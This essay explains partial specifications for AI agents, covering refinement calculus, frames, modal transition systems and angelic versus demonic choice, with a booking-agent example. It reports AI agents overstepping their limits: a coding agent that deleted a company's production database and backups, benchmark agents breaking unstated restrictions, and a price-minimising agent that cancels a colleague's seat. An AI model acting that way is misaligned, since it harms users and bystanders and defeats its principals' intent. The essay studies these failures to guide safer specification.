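# Deliberately Incomplete Specifications for Learned Agents

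## What a partial specification is and why people write them

A specification divides a system's possible behaviours into permitted and forbidden ones. A partial specification permits several different behaviours without ranking them, so someone or something else has to choose. The set of permitted behaviours is the chooser's latitude. Software engineers and people who draft contracts have long written partial specifications. Companies now write them for AI agents, which are programs that book travel, edit code or run servers on a person's behalf. These agents' behaviour comes largely from training rather than from hand-written instructions.

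The specification of a cash machine, for example, has to ensure that the customer receives the money and gets the card back. The order makes no difference to that purpose, so the specifier may leave it to whoever builds the machine, as Refsdal, Runde and Stølen explain in *Underspecification, Inherent Nondeterminism and Probability in Sequence Diagrams* (2006). A machine that returns the card first and one that pays out first are both correct.

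### Permitted behaviours and scores

A behaviour here is a whole sequence of steps. In the engineering account given by *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020), a specification states which sequences of observable steps are acceptable or required, and the code determines how the system produces them. If *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, a specification selects a subset *S*, and a system meets the specification when all its behaviours are in *S*. The specification is partial when *S* has more than one member.

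*Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) applies the same idea to a single step. It counts the next states that the text allows when a system in a given state takes a given action. The paper calls the step well specified if the count is one, a fork if it is two or more, and a gap if it is zero. People ordinarily call both forks and gaps "gaps". Two teams can each follow such a text and still build systems that behave differently. Each system is a refinement of the text, meaning that it keeps every guarantee in the text and can therefore be used in its place.

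Four more terms come from machine learning. A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its next action from what it has observed. A reward is a number that scores an agent's action in the situation where it takes it. An optimizer is any process, such as training or search, that selects behaviour for a high score on some objective. Training does this by adjusting a model's internal numbers in small steps that improve the score. A proxy objective is the measurable objective an agent is given, which covers only part of what its principal (the person it acts for) values.

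*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) illustrates the last of these with a robot that has to move a mug. The designer wants the mug in its new place within a certain time, with nothing broken. To express this, the designer might write a formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalises slowness and a wrong final position. The formula usually captures the wish imperfectly, and the deployed robot's behaviour can differ from both. Rudner and Toner call the wish the ideal specification, the formula the design specification, and the behaviour the revealed specification. This usage is common in machine learning, where "specification" often means the objective itself.

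A specification in the strict sense only sorts behaviors into allowed and disallowed, while a reward, the other sense, ranks them. The strict specification puts a cash machine that returns the card first and one that pays first in the same category, and does not rank one above the other. Most agents work under both, with some limits they must keep and a score they should raise, and the score determines what they do within the limits.

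### Gaps, vague words and dice

People call an instruction "open" or "loose" for largely unrelated reasons. Sometimes the specifier left a gap on purpose. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, a paper on natural and formal languages, find more than one attitude behind such gaps. Someone who asks for "any reasonable color scheme" may not mind which one they get, in which case variation is harmless. A manager who tells an engineer to handle the deployment has no view on the details but is relying on the engineer to have a good one. Some ways of handling it would be plainly wrong, and choosing one of them would be a failure even though the instruction didn't forbid it.

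Wagner and colleagues build this into their definition of a task, which is the set of outputs that satisfy both the explicit constraints and the implicit ones, those the user expects without stating them. They add latent preferences, which people discover only when they see a result they dislike. For example, a bank might think it has no preference about whether a cash machine gives out the money or returns the card first, until it finds that customers take the money and forget the card.

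Other gaps are oversights. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties probably did not intend delivery to be due after a hurricane had wiped out the crop, or payment to be due for rotten peas, but this seemingly complete contract leaves out both exceptions. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts a more damaging case, reported at PocketOS, a company whose system car-rental businesses relied on. A coding agent was working on a task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The user meant the work to stay there, but the instruction did not enforce that limit, and the agent deleted the company's production database and its backups.

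An oversight in a specification looks exactly like permission. Refsdal and colleagues sort behaviours into positive (acceptable), negative (unacceptable) and inconclusive (not yet considered by the specifier). They observe that positive and inconclusive behaviours are equivalent for someone building the system, since the system may do either. Whether an omission was deliberate depends on what the specifier intended, which often can't be determined from the text alone.

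Vagueness is a different defect, in which the specifier addresses the matter but in words whose boundaries are unclear. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), its account of the public document that sets out how its models should behave, gives the example of "helpful and safe", a phrase whose requirements depend heavily on context and on value judgments about which people disagree. Vague wording can still determine what to do, however. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) treats ambiguity as a property of language and underspecification as a lack of information. A request is underspecified when its content and the available context together fail to determine one intended course of action. "Book the usual" is vague, but its meaning is definite to an assistant who has booked the same train forty times. "Delete the old branch" is in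 plain English, but if there are six old branches, it doesn't specify which one to delete.

An experiment in *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that vague limits and missing ones have quite different effects in practice. The researchers ran five language models on 48 computer tasks, with each model inside four different harnesses (the software that feeds a model its context and runs its tools). With every restriction stated, the agents finished 77.0% of runs and kept to the restrictions in 98.7%. Compliance fell to 46.6% when the restrictions were ambiguous and to 4.7% when they were left out. The completion rate without the restrictions was 77.5%, so someone looking only at completed tasks would not have noticed the problem. Because the agents never received the missing restrictions, the 4.7% figure measures how often their own way of doing the job happened to fall within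 what the principal wanted, rather than disobedience. The benchmark put restricted tools within the agents' reach, so the rate for everyday work could well be higher.

The fourth thing is random behaviour, which is easy to mistake for latitude because both involve several possible outcomes. A program that simulates a coin flip must be able to produce both heads and tails, and a password generator that always returned the same permitted password would be worthless. These programs must be capable of producing the different alternatives, whereas the cash machine can use just one and return the card first every time. Refsdal and colleagues combine the two in an example where a die simulates a coin, with odd numbers counting as heads and even numbers as tails. The die must be capable of both results, but the specification leaves open which odd number and which even number it shows, so a crooked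 die that only ever lands on 1 or 6 is acceptable.

A partial specification limits which behaviours are permitted, but not how often each one occurs. The agent may spread its choices evenly or make the same one every time. If something pushes it towards certain permitted behaviours, it will choose those.

### Why not close the gaps?

The simplest reason people write partial specifications is that nobody can foresee every case. Economists and legal scholars have studied this problem for decades as incomplete contracts, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply their findings to the rewards that designers write for AI systems. Contract drafters fail to imagine some circumstances, decide that others are too unlikely to be worth a lawyer's time, and care about some things that no court could verify. Similarly, reward designers overlook some side effects, find that some engineering costs too much,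 and have some goals that no known method can teach. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in the reward are routine and largely unavoidable.

They also describe contracts that the parties could complete but choose not to. If the parties expect better information later, it can be wiser to sign a short contract and renegotiate, or to let a court fill the gaps once the facts are known. OpenAI similarly compares its own document to a written constitution that cannot anticipate every case and needs rulings and clarifications as cases arise.

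People also leave specifications incomplete because the agent may know better than they do how to do the work. They hire specialists because they cannot state in advance what a specialist would do. Wagner and colleagues place full specification at the point where describing the intent is effectively the same as implementing it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the character Anthropic intends its Claude models to have, appeals to the trust that people place in experienced senior professionals, who work from judgment rather than from a checklist. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) likewise calls for good judgment in situations that the instructions do not explicitly address, within the bounds of human intent and oversight.

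Too many tight rules also stop an agent from being useful. Askell and colleagues write that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'" from Anthropic's point of view. One of their examples is a rule that the model should always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics. A model that followed this rule rigidly would give the advice even when it didn't help the person. They suspect the rule would also teach the model, more generally, to care more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to.

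Finally, users differ in what they want. Some prefer terse answers and others long ones, so no single rule would suit everyone. OpenAI handles this with a fairly small set of hard rules that no user or developer can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can override, covering matters such as tone, depth and format.

Leaving gaps in a specification also has drawbacks. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgment to rules, but they concede that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder for a manipulator to talk a model out of. They favour rules where mistakes would be severe. OpenAI argues that ambiguity does more harm as models become more capable. Evidence from current agents gives this concern some support. Ji and colleagues wrote 2,208 instructions for routine server and software maintenance, most of them unclear about the action, its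 target or its scope. Across five combinations of agent and model, the agent acted on the wrong thing or did more than the job required in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. When information was missing, the agents usually guessed instead of stopping.

### Seven itineraries

A small example shows what an optimizer adds to a partial specification. A traveller asks a booking agent for a trip that costs at most 600 euros and arrives by 09:00. Of the seven itineraries on offer, the specification forbids F, which costs 640 euros, and G, which arrives at 10:30. It permits the other five. Each also has a harm score (higher is worse), which the specification omits.

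| Permitted itinerary | Price (euros) | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 580 | 0 |
| B | 520 | 0 |
| C | 450 | 1 |
| D | 390 | 2 |
| E | 210 | 20 |

Itinerary E is cheap because it cancels a colleague's booking and takes the seat. The traveller would have ruled this out at once but did not think of it, so E remains in the permitted set.

The specification alone does not favour E. An agent that picked at random among the five options would choose E one time in five, and the average harm would be (0 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 20) / 5 = 4.6. If the traveller adds a sensible-sounding instruction to minimise the price within the rules, the agent compares 580, 520, 450, 390 and 210 and always books E, with a harm of 20. It does this without breaking a rule or making an arithmetic mistake. Price is a proxy objective here, because it is only one of many things the traveller values.

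E is both the cheapest and the worst option for the same reason, which is that the 210-euro fare exists only at the colleague's expense. An optimizer looking for low prices will tend to find options that are cheap at someone else's expense, and there is a theorem on how far this goes when an objective omits things that people care about.

The disaster came from leaving out very little information. Wagner and colleagues measure how specific a task is by how far it narrows the possible outputs. When the outputs are equally likely, this is the logarithm of the ratio of possible outputs to acceptable ones. The traveller's two rules cut seven itineraries to five, and log₂(7/5) is about 0.49 bits. A third rule, to leave other people's bookings alone, would cut them to four and bring the total to about 0.81 bits, an increase of about a third of a bit.

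Adding that rule repairs the example. With E excluded, the agent books D, at 390 euros and a harm of 2. The repair is easy because the table has only seven options and lists the harm of each. A real booking agent searches thousands of fares with no harm listed, and the next cheap fare may also be cheap for a reason nobody has thought of. The traveller could instead leave the agent no latitude and order itinerary B by name, but then there would be little point in having an agent.

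A human clerk with the same two rules and the same instruction to save money would almost certainly have left the colleague's seat alone. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield would attribute this to the law and custom around human contracts, which supply the terms nobody wrote down. An optimizer has those terms only if someone has found a way to include them. The traveller has good reasons to leave the choice open and cannot list everything that might go wrong with it, and so needs to know when, in general, it is safe to give an optimizer latitude.

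## How one specification refines another

An agent that always books itinerary E satisfies the traveller's two rules, and so does one that always books A. If the traveller tightens the rules, some agents that satisfied the old version will fail the new one. Computer scientists defined such relations exactly in the 1970s and 1980s. They wrote the definitions for ordinary programs, but the definitions apply to anything that turns one state of affairs into another. They start from a way of calculating which results a program is certain to achieve.

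### Weakest preconditions

A program's state is the set of values that its variables hold at a given moment, and running the program changes the state. Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, introduced the weakest precondition, written wp(*S*, *R*). It is the condition that holds in exactly those starting states from which program *S* is certain to finish in a state where *R* is true. It is called "weakest" because it is the least demanding condition that guarantees this result.

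The command *x* := *x* − 1 lowers *x* by one. Suppose the desired result is *x* ≥ 0. Substituting *x* − 1 for *x* in that result gives the weakest precondition, *x* − 1 ≥ 0, or *x* ≥ 1. If the program runs the command twice, the calculation works backwards from the end. The second run must start with *x* ≥ 1, so the first must end with *x* ≥ 1 and therefore start with *x* ≥ 2.

Dijkstra's programs can also leave a choice open. A guarded command pairs an instruction with a condition, called the guard, and the instruction may run only if its guard is true. To store the larger of *x* and *y* in *m*, Dijkstra wrote one command that copies *x* if *x* ≥ *y* and another that copies *y* if *y* ≥ *x*. When the numbers are equal, both guards are true and the program may take either branch. When no guard is true, the program aborts. The weakest precondition therefore requires that at least one guard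 be true and that every branch with a true guard lead to the result, as if an opponent chose the branch.

Dijkstra had to overcome "considerable mental resistance" to nondeterministic programs. On the hardware he was used to, a program that behaved differently on two runs was a strong sign of a faulty machine. He still concluded that insisting on a single outcome would have ruined the simplicity of the method. He left it to circumstances whether a programmer later removes the choice, for instance because one branch is faster.

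### The specification statement

Ralph-Johan Back's doctoral thesis at the University of Helsinki, *On the correctness of refinement steps in program development* (1978), added specifications to Dijkstra's language. Programmers at the time often started from a rough description of a program and replaced it piece by piece with something closer to code. Many of these steps were too intricate to check by intuition, as Back (1980) explains in *Correctness Preserving Program Refinements*, the revised version of the thesis. He wanted to prove each step formally, which required specifications and programs to be written in one language.

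Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner (1988), in *On the Refinement Calculus*, write a specification as *w*:[*pre*, *post*]. It means that if the starting state satisfies *pre*, the program must finish in a state that satisfies *post*, and it may change only the variables in *w*. The list *w* is the frame, and everything outside it must stay as it was. The formal meaning is a weakest precondition:

wp(*w*:[*pre*, *post*], *R*) = *pre* ∧ (∀*w*. *post* ⇒ *R*)

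In words, the specification is certain to achieve *R* if *pre* holds and every value of *w* that satisfies *post* also satisfies *R*. The "every" (∀) covers only the variables in the frame, and the others keep their starting values. A subscript zero in *post* marks a starting value, so *n*:[*n* > 0, *n* = *n*₀ − 1] means "if *n* is positive, lower it by one". (When *post* mentions starting values, one more substitution turns them back into ordinary variables at the end.)

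A specification has the same kind of meaning as a program, and a developer can write one into a half-finished program where code will eventually go. Morgan and colleagues treat programs as the specifications that a computer can execute directly.

One of their examples shows how much depends on the frame. The specification *x*,*y*:[true, *x* = *y*] accepts any starting state and requires the two variables to end up equal. Starting from *x* = 3 and *y* = 5, the program may set *y* to 3, set *x* to 5, or set both to a third value such as 8. The specification *x*:[true, *x* = *y*] has the same precondition and postcondition, but only *x* may change, so the program must copy *y* into *x*.

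The formula confirms this. Suppose the desired result *R* is that *x* ends at 5. With only *x* in the frame, the condition is that every *x* equal to *y* is also equal to 5, which is true whenever *y* starts at 5. With both variables in the frame, the condition is that any two equal numbers are both 5. This is false because both could be 8, so no starting state guarantees the result. Morgan and colleagues prove that the version with the narrow frame has the same weakest precondition as the command *x* := *y* for every possible *R*, so narrowing the frame is enough to turn a free choice of equal values into a plain copy.

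### When one can replace the other

A program or specification *Q* refines *P*, written *P* ⊑ *Q*, when *Q* satisfies every specification that *P* satisfies. Formally, wp(*P*, *R*) must imply wp(*Q*, *R*) for every result *R*. Anyone who relied on *P* can then accept *Q* in its place. The definition covers guarantees about the state in which a program finishes, so *Q* may lack some other properties of *P*, such as keeping a value secret.

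One specification can refine another by accepting more starting states or by allowing fewer outcomes. Morgan and colleagues illustrate both with two small programs. The original may halve *x* if *x* is divisible by 2, and may divide *x* by 3 if *x* is divisible by 3. The replacement halves *x* if it is even and otherwise divides it by 3, dropping any remainder.

| Starting value of *x* | Original may produce | Replacement produces |
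|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 or 2 | 3 |
| 7 | anything (it aborts) | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 |

The replacement settles a choice at 6 that the original left open, and it finishes properly at 7, where the original gave no guarantee. It never produces a result that the original ruled out.

A specification statement accepts more starting states when its precondition is weaker. Replacing *n* > 0 with *n* ≥ 0 in the "lower *n* by one" specification is a refinement because the new version also handles zero. A specification statement allows fewer outcomes when its postcondition is stronger or its frame is smaller. Changing "finish with *n* ≥ 0" to "finish with *n* > 0" strengthens the postcondition. The specification that copies *y* into *x* likewise refines the one that makes them equal in any way. Changes in the opposite direction are not refinements. A booking agent that serves only customers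 with a company credit card can't replace one that serves everybody, however well it treats the customers it accepts.

The agent that always books A and the agent that always books E both refine the traveller's two rules. Neither refines the other, since each guarantees an itinerary that the other never books. So the refinement order gives no reason to prefer A to E. Both agents provide every guarantee the traveller asked for, which did not include one about the colleague's seat.

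Refinement is useful on large projects because developers can carry it out in stages and in separate places. If each version of a program refines the one before, the last refines the first. Back built this into his account so that a series of small proofs would add up to one large one. Refinement is also monotonic, which means that refining a part refines the whole. If *F*(*P*) is a program that contains *P*, and *P* ⊑ *Q*, then *F*(*P*) ⊑ *F*(*Q*). Morgan and colleagues prove this for the three basic ways of building programs: running commands in sequence, choosing between them and repeating them. Morgan (2009) notes in *How to brew-up a refinement ordering* that a programmer can therefore refine one small part of a big program without destroying colleagues' work.

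A travel company could use this theorem to divide up its booking agent. One team specifies a search component that returns any itinerary satisfying the two rules, and another writes a payment component that works with any of them. The first team can later narrow the search to the cheapest qualifying fare without consulting the second, because payment already works for all five itineraries. The theorem ensures that the combined system keeps all its earlier guarantees, but those never included the colleague's seat.

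### Specifications that permit everything or nothing

The command called abort sits at one end of the refinement order. It may do anything, including never finishing, so every program refines it. A specification behaves like abort whenever its precondition is false. Morgan and colleagues illustrate this with a specification whose precondition requires *n* to be both below and above zero, and whose postcondition is some very difficult property of *n*. The command *n* := 17 is a correct refinement because the precondition never holds, so the command never has to establish the postcondition.

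The same thing happens, less obviously, in single cases. Suppose the specification is "set *n* to a whole-number square root of its starting value". If *n* starts at 4, both 2 and −2 are permitted. If it starts at 3, there is no such root, and Morgan and colleagues let the program's behaviour be "wholly arbitrary". Boiten (2011), in *Perspicuity and Granularity in Refinement*, calls a similar form of refinement the "contract" model, because it constrains the implementation only where the original precondition holds. Where the precondition doesn't hold, even the frame no longer restricts what the program may change. This is because the formula begins with *pre*, so if *pre* is false, the whole condition is false for every result, including the result that nothing outside the frame has changed.

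The specification [true, false] is at the other end. It has to work from every starting state and finish in a state where "false" is true. No such state exists, so no one can build it. Its weakest precondition is nevertheless true for any *R*, because it has no outcomes that could violate *R*, and it therefore refines every program. Morgan and colleagues call it a miracle, after Dijkstra's Law of the Excluded Miracle, by which wp(*S*, false) = false for every real program *S*.

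A specification is miraculous if it fails the feasibility test, which requires that, for each starting state that satisfies *pre*, at least one value for the variables in *w* makes *post* true. The square-root specification fails if its precondition is "true", because no value makes *post* true when *n* is 3, but it passes if its precondition is "*n* is a perfect square".

Miracles usually arise by mistake, and a frame can cause one. Suppose a developer has to set *x* to zero while changing only *x*, and decides that the last step will be *x* := *y*. The step before it must then ensure that *y* is zero. But *y* is outside the frame, so that step is *x*:[true, *y* = 0], which can change only *x* and therefore cannot succeed if *y* starts at 5.

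The rules of Morgan and colleagues allow a developer to refine a specification into an infeasible one, called a miracle. Leaving out a feasibility check keeps the rules simple, but the developer may take longer to notice a dead end. The omission can't produce a wrong program, because a miracle can only be refined into other miracles, never into code that runs. A trained agent lacks this protection because it will do something whatever its instructions are, and if they are infeasible, anything it does breaks them. Whoever writes the instructions therefore has to check that they are feasible before the agent starts.

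### A frame for the booking agent

Let *b* be the traveller's own booking and *c* everyone else's. The original rules amount to *b*,*c*:[true, *b* costs at most 600 euros and arrives by 09:00]. The frame includes *c*, though nobody intended it to, because rules that don't specify what may change allow everything to change. Itinerary E requires a change to *c*, since the agent has to cancel the colleague's booking to get the seat.

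Now the traveller adds the clause "change only my own booking", which reduces the frame to *b*. E is no longer permitted, but A, B, C and D still are, so an agent told to minimise the price books D.

The rule "leave other people's bookings alone" had the same effect on the seven itineraries, but someone had to think of other people's bookings to write it. The frame clause mentions only what the traveller wants changed. It would also exclude a fare that was cheap because the agent cancelled the traveller's hotel, or one that used up a relative's air miles, even if the traveller had imagined neither. The clause has no effect on harm that comes with the booking itself. C and D keep their scores of 1 and 2, and if the itinerary with a harm of 20 had been a flight on an unsafe airline, the clause would not have excluded it.

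The precondition also needs care. If A to D sell out, leaving only E, F and G, no permitted booking exists and the framed specification is infeasible. It is safer to keep the precondition "true" and add a second acceptable outcome, in which the agent leaves the booking as it was if no suitable itinerary exists, than to add the precondition "if a suitable itinerary is available". Morgan and colleagues do the latter by default, supplying "assuming it is possible" where the specifier omits the precondition. That convention is reasonable for programs but would be bad here, because when no itinerary is suitable the precondition is false, the whole specification stops applying, including the frame, and booking E becomes permissible again.

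### What a frame costs

Frames work well inside a program because the variables are few and all declared. Morgan and colleagues define the frame as a selection from that fixed list. They contrast this with Z, a specification notation that is deliberately not tied to a fixed state, so that people can assemble large specifications from smaller ones. They find that this openness hinders the development of actual code.

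A booking agent's world has no such list. Booking any itinerary also lowers the traveller's bank balance, leaves fewer free seats, puts a confirmation in an inbox and adds a line to the airline's records. It may also raise the fare for the next customer. Taken literally, "change only my own booking" rules out A to D as well as E, which makes the specification a miracle because no itinerary can satisfy it.

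So the traveller has to widen the frame, and each addition gives the agent back some latitude. Adding the bank balance permits the payment, but also a transfer to somebody else. Adding "the airline's reservation records" permits the new entry, but also readmits E, because the colleague's booking is in the same records. How much a frame protects depends on how finely the specifier divides up the world. For example, a frame would exclude E if it listed individual bookings instead of whole databases.

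Researchers in artificial intelligence call a version of this difficulty the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* traces it to a 1969 paper by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes. In its narrow, technical form, the problem is how to describe the effects of actions in logic without also writing many formulas about what the actions leave unchanged. Painting a box changes its colour, but the description must also imply that the box stays where it is. *On the frame problem in procedure specifications* (Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, 1995) addresses the problem in specifications of procedures, the named pieces of code that other code calls.

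The two problems differ somewhat. The logician wants a short way to state that everything else stays the same. The traveller's clause states this in five words, but it is false of every useful action. The traveller needs a description of acceptable side effects, such as one payment of the ticket price to the airline, and that description is itself a partial specification with gaps. Even so, a specifier who forgets a prohibition gets E, whereas one who forgets an acceptable side effect gets an agent that can't do its job, which is easy to notice.

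### Required and allowed steps

A specification statement relates the state before to the state after and leaves out everything in between. An agent that works for an hour takes many steps, and its principal may care about those too. Modal transition systems, which date back to Larsen and Thomsen's *A modal process logic* (1988), are a second way to specify how much freedom an agent has. A modal transition system is a diagram of states joined by labelled steps, each either required or allowed. Every implementation must include the required steps, may include or omit the allowed ones, and must not include any step missing from the diagram.

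Antonik, Huth and colleagues (2008), in *20 Years of Modal and Mixed Specifications*, use the example of a measuring device to show why diagrams distinguish required steps from allowed ones. Under one specification, the device receives a request, polls its sensor and reports the value. Under another, which covers only record-keeping, it logs every value it polls. If diagrams have only one kind of step, the first specification forbids logging and the second forbids requests and reports, so no device can satisfy both. With two kinds, the first can allow logging without requiring it, and the second can do the same for requests and reports. A device that receives a request, polls, logs and reports then satisfies both.

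One such diagram refines another if it keeps every required step and adds no step that the other didn't allow, and if the same is true in the states those steps lead to. A designer can therefore make an optional step required or delete it. When every remaining step is required, the diagram describes a finished implementation.

The traveller might allow the booking agent to search fares, place temporary holds on seats and ask the traveller questions, and require a final report of what it has booked. Cancelling another person's booking appears nowhere in the diagram, so it is forbidden, much as it was under the frame. The traveller needs to specify both permitted and required steps, because listing only requirements and allowing everything else would lead back to E, while listing only permissions would mean accepting an agent that does nothing. Boiten notes the same consequence for trace refinement,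 which checks only that whatever happens was allowed, so a system in which no operation can ever run passes.

A modal transition system can't be a miracle. Since every required step is also allowed, a designer can always build the required steps and discard the rest. Antonik and colleagues also describe mixed specifications, in which a step can be required but not allowed. This lets people write conflicting demands into one diagram and then discover, from the lack of any implementation, that the demands are irreconcilable.

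Passing the step-by-step test for refinement guarantees that every implementation of the refined diagram also implements the original, but failing the test doesn't rule this out. Antonik and colleagues give an example of two diagrams that have exactly the same implementations, although one fails the test against the other.

Designers can also use these diagrams to look for faults. They draw the fault as a separate diagram and check whether any implementation satisfies both that diagram and the intended specification. If none does, no system that meets the specification can have the fault. But designers can only check for faults that someone has thought of, and the traveller had not thought of E.

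## Who makes the open choices

The traveller's two rules leave five itineraries open, and the result the traveller can count on depends on who picks. A single good itinerary is enough if the traveller picks, but all five have to be acceptable if somebody with other priorities does. Computer scientists call an open choice angelic when they assume that whoever makes it will do what is best for the specifier, and demonic when they assume the worst. Mamouras (2016) uses the term dual nondeterminism for the combination of the two in *Synthesis of Strategies Using the Hoare Logic of Angelic and Demonic Nondeterminism*.

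### One good branch or all of them

Suppose a program may run either *S* or *T*, and someone wants the result *R*. As before, wp(*S*, *R*) is the condition on the starting state under which *S* is certain to achieve *R*. Back and von Wright (1997), in *Refinement Calculus*, write the demonic choice as *S* ⊓ *T* and the angelic choice as *S* ⊔ *T*. The weakest preconditions are:

wp(*S* ⊓ *T*, *R*) = wp(*S*, *R*) ∧ wp(*T*, *R*)

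wp(*S* ⊔ *T*, *R*) = wp(*S*, *R*) ∨ wp(*T*, *R*)

If the choice between *S* and *T* is demonic, both must be certain to achieve *R*, but if it is angelic, only one of them must be. For example, suppose *S* adds 1 to *x*, *T* adds 2, and the goal is *x* ≥ 2. *S* achieves the goal if *x* starts at 1 or more, and *T* achieves it if *x* starts at 0 or more. The demonic choice is therefore certain to achieve the goal only if *x* ≥ 1 at the start, while *x* ≥ 0 is enough for the angelic choice because the chooser will take *T* when *x* is 0.

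Dijkstra's guarded commands are demonic, and so are Morgan's specification statements, whose formula requires every value that satisfies *post* to satisfy *R* as well. Barman, Bodík and colleagues (2010), in *Programming with Angelic Nondeterminism*, give the formula for an angelic specification statement, which they write with curly brackets:

wp(*w*:{*pre*, *post*}, *R*) = *pre* ∧ (∃*w*. *post* ∧ *R*)

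Here "some" (∃) replaces "every", so one value that satisfies both *post* and *R* is enough.

Angelic guarantees are easy to oversell because they don't combine. If *x* starts at 0, an angelic choice between adding 1 and adding 2 can achieve either *x* = 1 or *x* = 2, but not both. Back and von Wright accept this because they fix the goal before the program runs. Likewise, under the angelic reading, the traveller can have either a harm of 0 (with A or B) or a price of 210 euros (with E), but no itinerary offers both. Demonic guarantees do combine, so if every permitted itinerary costs at most 600 euros and every one arrives by 09:00, whichever one the agent books will meet both limits.

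The two kinds of choice also differ in how they can be refined. A refinement must keep every existing guarantee. It can remove an option from a demonic choice, because if *S* and *T* both achieve *R*, then *S* alone does. It can also add an option to an angelic choice, because the chooser can still pick any of the earlier options.

The same edit can therefore strengthen or weaken a specification, depending on who chooses. Suppose the traveller deletes E from the list. If the agent's choice is demonic, the guaranteed limit on harm improves from 20 to 2. If the traveller chooses, they only lose an option, and the lowest available fare rises from 210 to 390 euros.

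### A game between an angel and a demon

Back and von Wright explain these definitions as a game, a subject they returned to in *Contracts, Games, and Refinement* (2000). The angel is the agent whose goals we want to further, and the demon stands for everyone else. The program supplies the rules, and the starting state is the opening position. The angel moves at each angelic choice and the demon at each demonic one. The angel wins if the game ends in a state where *R* is true, and a player who has to move but has no legal move loses. A miracle, the specification that no one can build, therefore satisfies every goal, because the demon has to move and immediately loses for lack of a legal move.

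A strategy specifies a move for every position where the angel has to move, and a winning strategy succeeds whatever the demon does. Back and von Wright prove that the angel has a winning strategy from a starting state exactly when the weakest precondition holds there. Their proof works up from the smallest parts of a program. The angel needs a winning strategy for every branch of a demonic choice, but for only one branch of an angelic choice. When *S* runs before *T*, the angel must play *S* to reach a state from which it can win *T*.

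The order of the moves can decide who wins. In one of Back and von Wright's exercises, the demon sets *x* to any natural number, the angel then sets *y*, and the angel wins if the two are equal. The angel can always win by copying *x*. If the angel has to set *y* first, the demon picks a different number for *x* and the angel loses. In logical notation, the original game corresponds to ∀*x* ∃*y*. *x* = *y*, which is true (for every *x* there is an equal *y*), and the reversed game to ∃*y* ∀*x*. *x* = *y*, which is false (no single *y* equals every *x*).

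Suppose that an airline assigns a terminal and a booking agent orders a taxi to it. However capable the agent is, it can guarantee that the taxi goes to the right terminal only if it orders after the airline has announced the terminal. For the same reason, it helps if the traveller approves an itinerary before the agent pays. The traveller then chooses last and can reject E, provided the agent's summary mentions the colleague's booking.

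### The booking agent as a demon

If the traveller is not there to approve anything, the agent's choice is final. The demonic reading then guarantees only that the harm is at most 20, while the angelic reading gives a harm of 0. The table shows how both figures change as the traveller deletes the most harmful itineraries one at a time.

| Itineraries left open | Worst harm (demonic) | Best harm (angelic) | Average harm of a random pick | Choice of a price-minimising agent |
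|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 20 | 0 | 4.6 | E, harm 20 |
| A, B, C, D | 2 | 0 | 0.75 | D, harm 2 |
| A, B, C | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | C, harm 1 |
| A, B | 0 | 0 | 0 | B, harm 0 |

In every row, the price-minimising agent does as much harm as the demon would. It has no ill will towards the colleague, but the cheaper itineraries in this list are also the more harmful ones. An agent that chose the most expensive itinerary within the budget would always book A and seem like an angel, although it would care no more about the colleague.

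Back and von Wright make a similar point about agents in general. Other agents "need not be hostile to our goals", since they may just have different priorities, but anyone who wants certainty and can't influence them has to prepare for the worst. Back and von Wright also explain that a deterministic machine can seem to choose freely because its users can't see the information that determines its choice. For example, the price-minimising agent will certainly book E, but a traveller who doesn't know its objective has to allow for all five itineraries.

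### The case for assuming the worst

These points lead to an argument about trained agents:

1. A partial specification permits several behaviours, and the agent settles which one occurs.
2. A trained agent settles this by its own objective, meaning whatever its training has led it to pursue.
3. Nobody fully knows that objective, so nobody can be certain that the agent will avoid any particular permitted behaviour.
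4. A claim that the agent is safe should hold for every behaviour that nobody can rule out.

If all four premises are true, safety claims should use the demonic reading. The traveller may claim that the harm will be at most 20, but may not claim a lower maximum without changing the rules.

The most questionable step in the argument is from not fully knowing an agent's objective to being unable to rule anything out. A traveller who has watched an agent book a thousand trips knows something about how it behaves, even if nobody can write down its objective. The strength of the safety claim also matters, because showing that an agent will never cause serious harm requires considering every permitted behaviour, whereas showing that such harm is unlikely requires knowing how often each behaviour occurs.

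Critics can also object that the demonic reading makes most useful latitude too risky to grant. Permission to send email includes permission to send the most damaging message anyone could write from that account, and permission to edit a company's code includes permission to delete it. To get a better guarantee, the specifier has to find and forbid the harmful options, but people often grant latitude because they can't list them all. Even in the small example, reducing the guaranteed harm to 0 raises the cheapest fare from 210 to 520 euros. The demonic reading also gives a careful clerk and a vandal the same guarantee if they have the same permissions, because it ignores everything else people know about them.

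One reply is to use probabilities. *Reasoning about probabilistic sequential programs* describes how Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan added angelic choice to a theory that already covered probabilistic programs. In such theories, a program's outcome has a numerical value rather than just being a success or a failure. A demonic choice has the value of its worst branch, an angelic choice has the value of its best, and a probabilistic choice has the average value of its branches, weighted by their probabilities.

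Suppose the traveller has good evidence that the agent books E at most once in 100 trips, but has no idea how it chooses among A, B, C and D. The traveller can assume the agent always picks the worst of those four, and the expected harm is still at most 0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.18. This is far below 20, and the traveller hasn't had to forbid anything. A designer can also design the agent to choose with set probabilities. Quantilizers, for example, choose at random among the higher-scoring actions.

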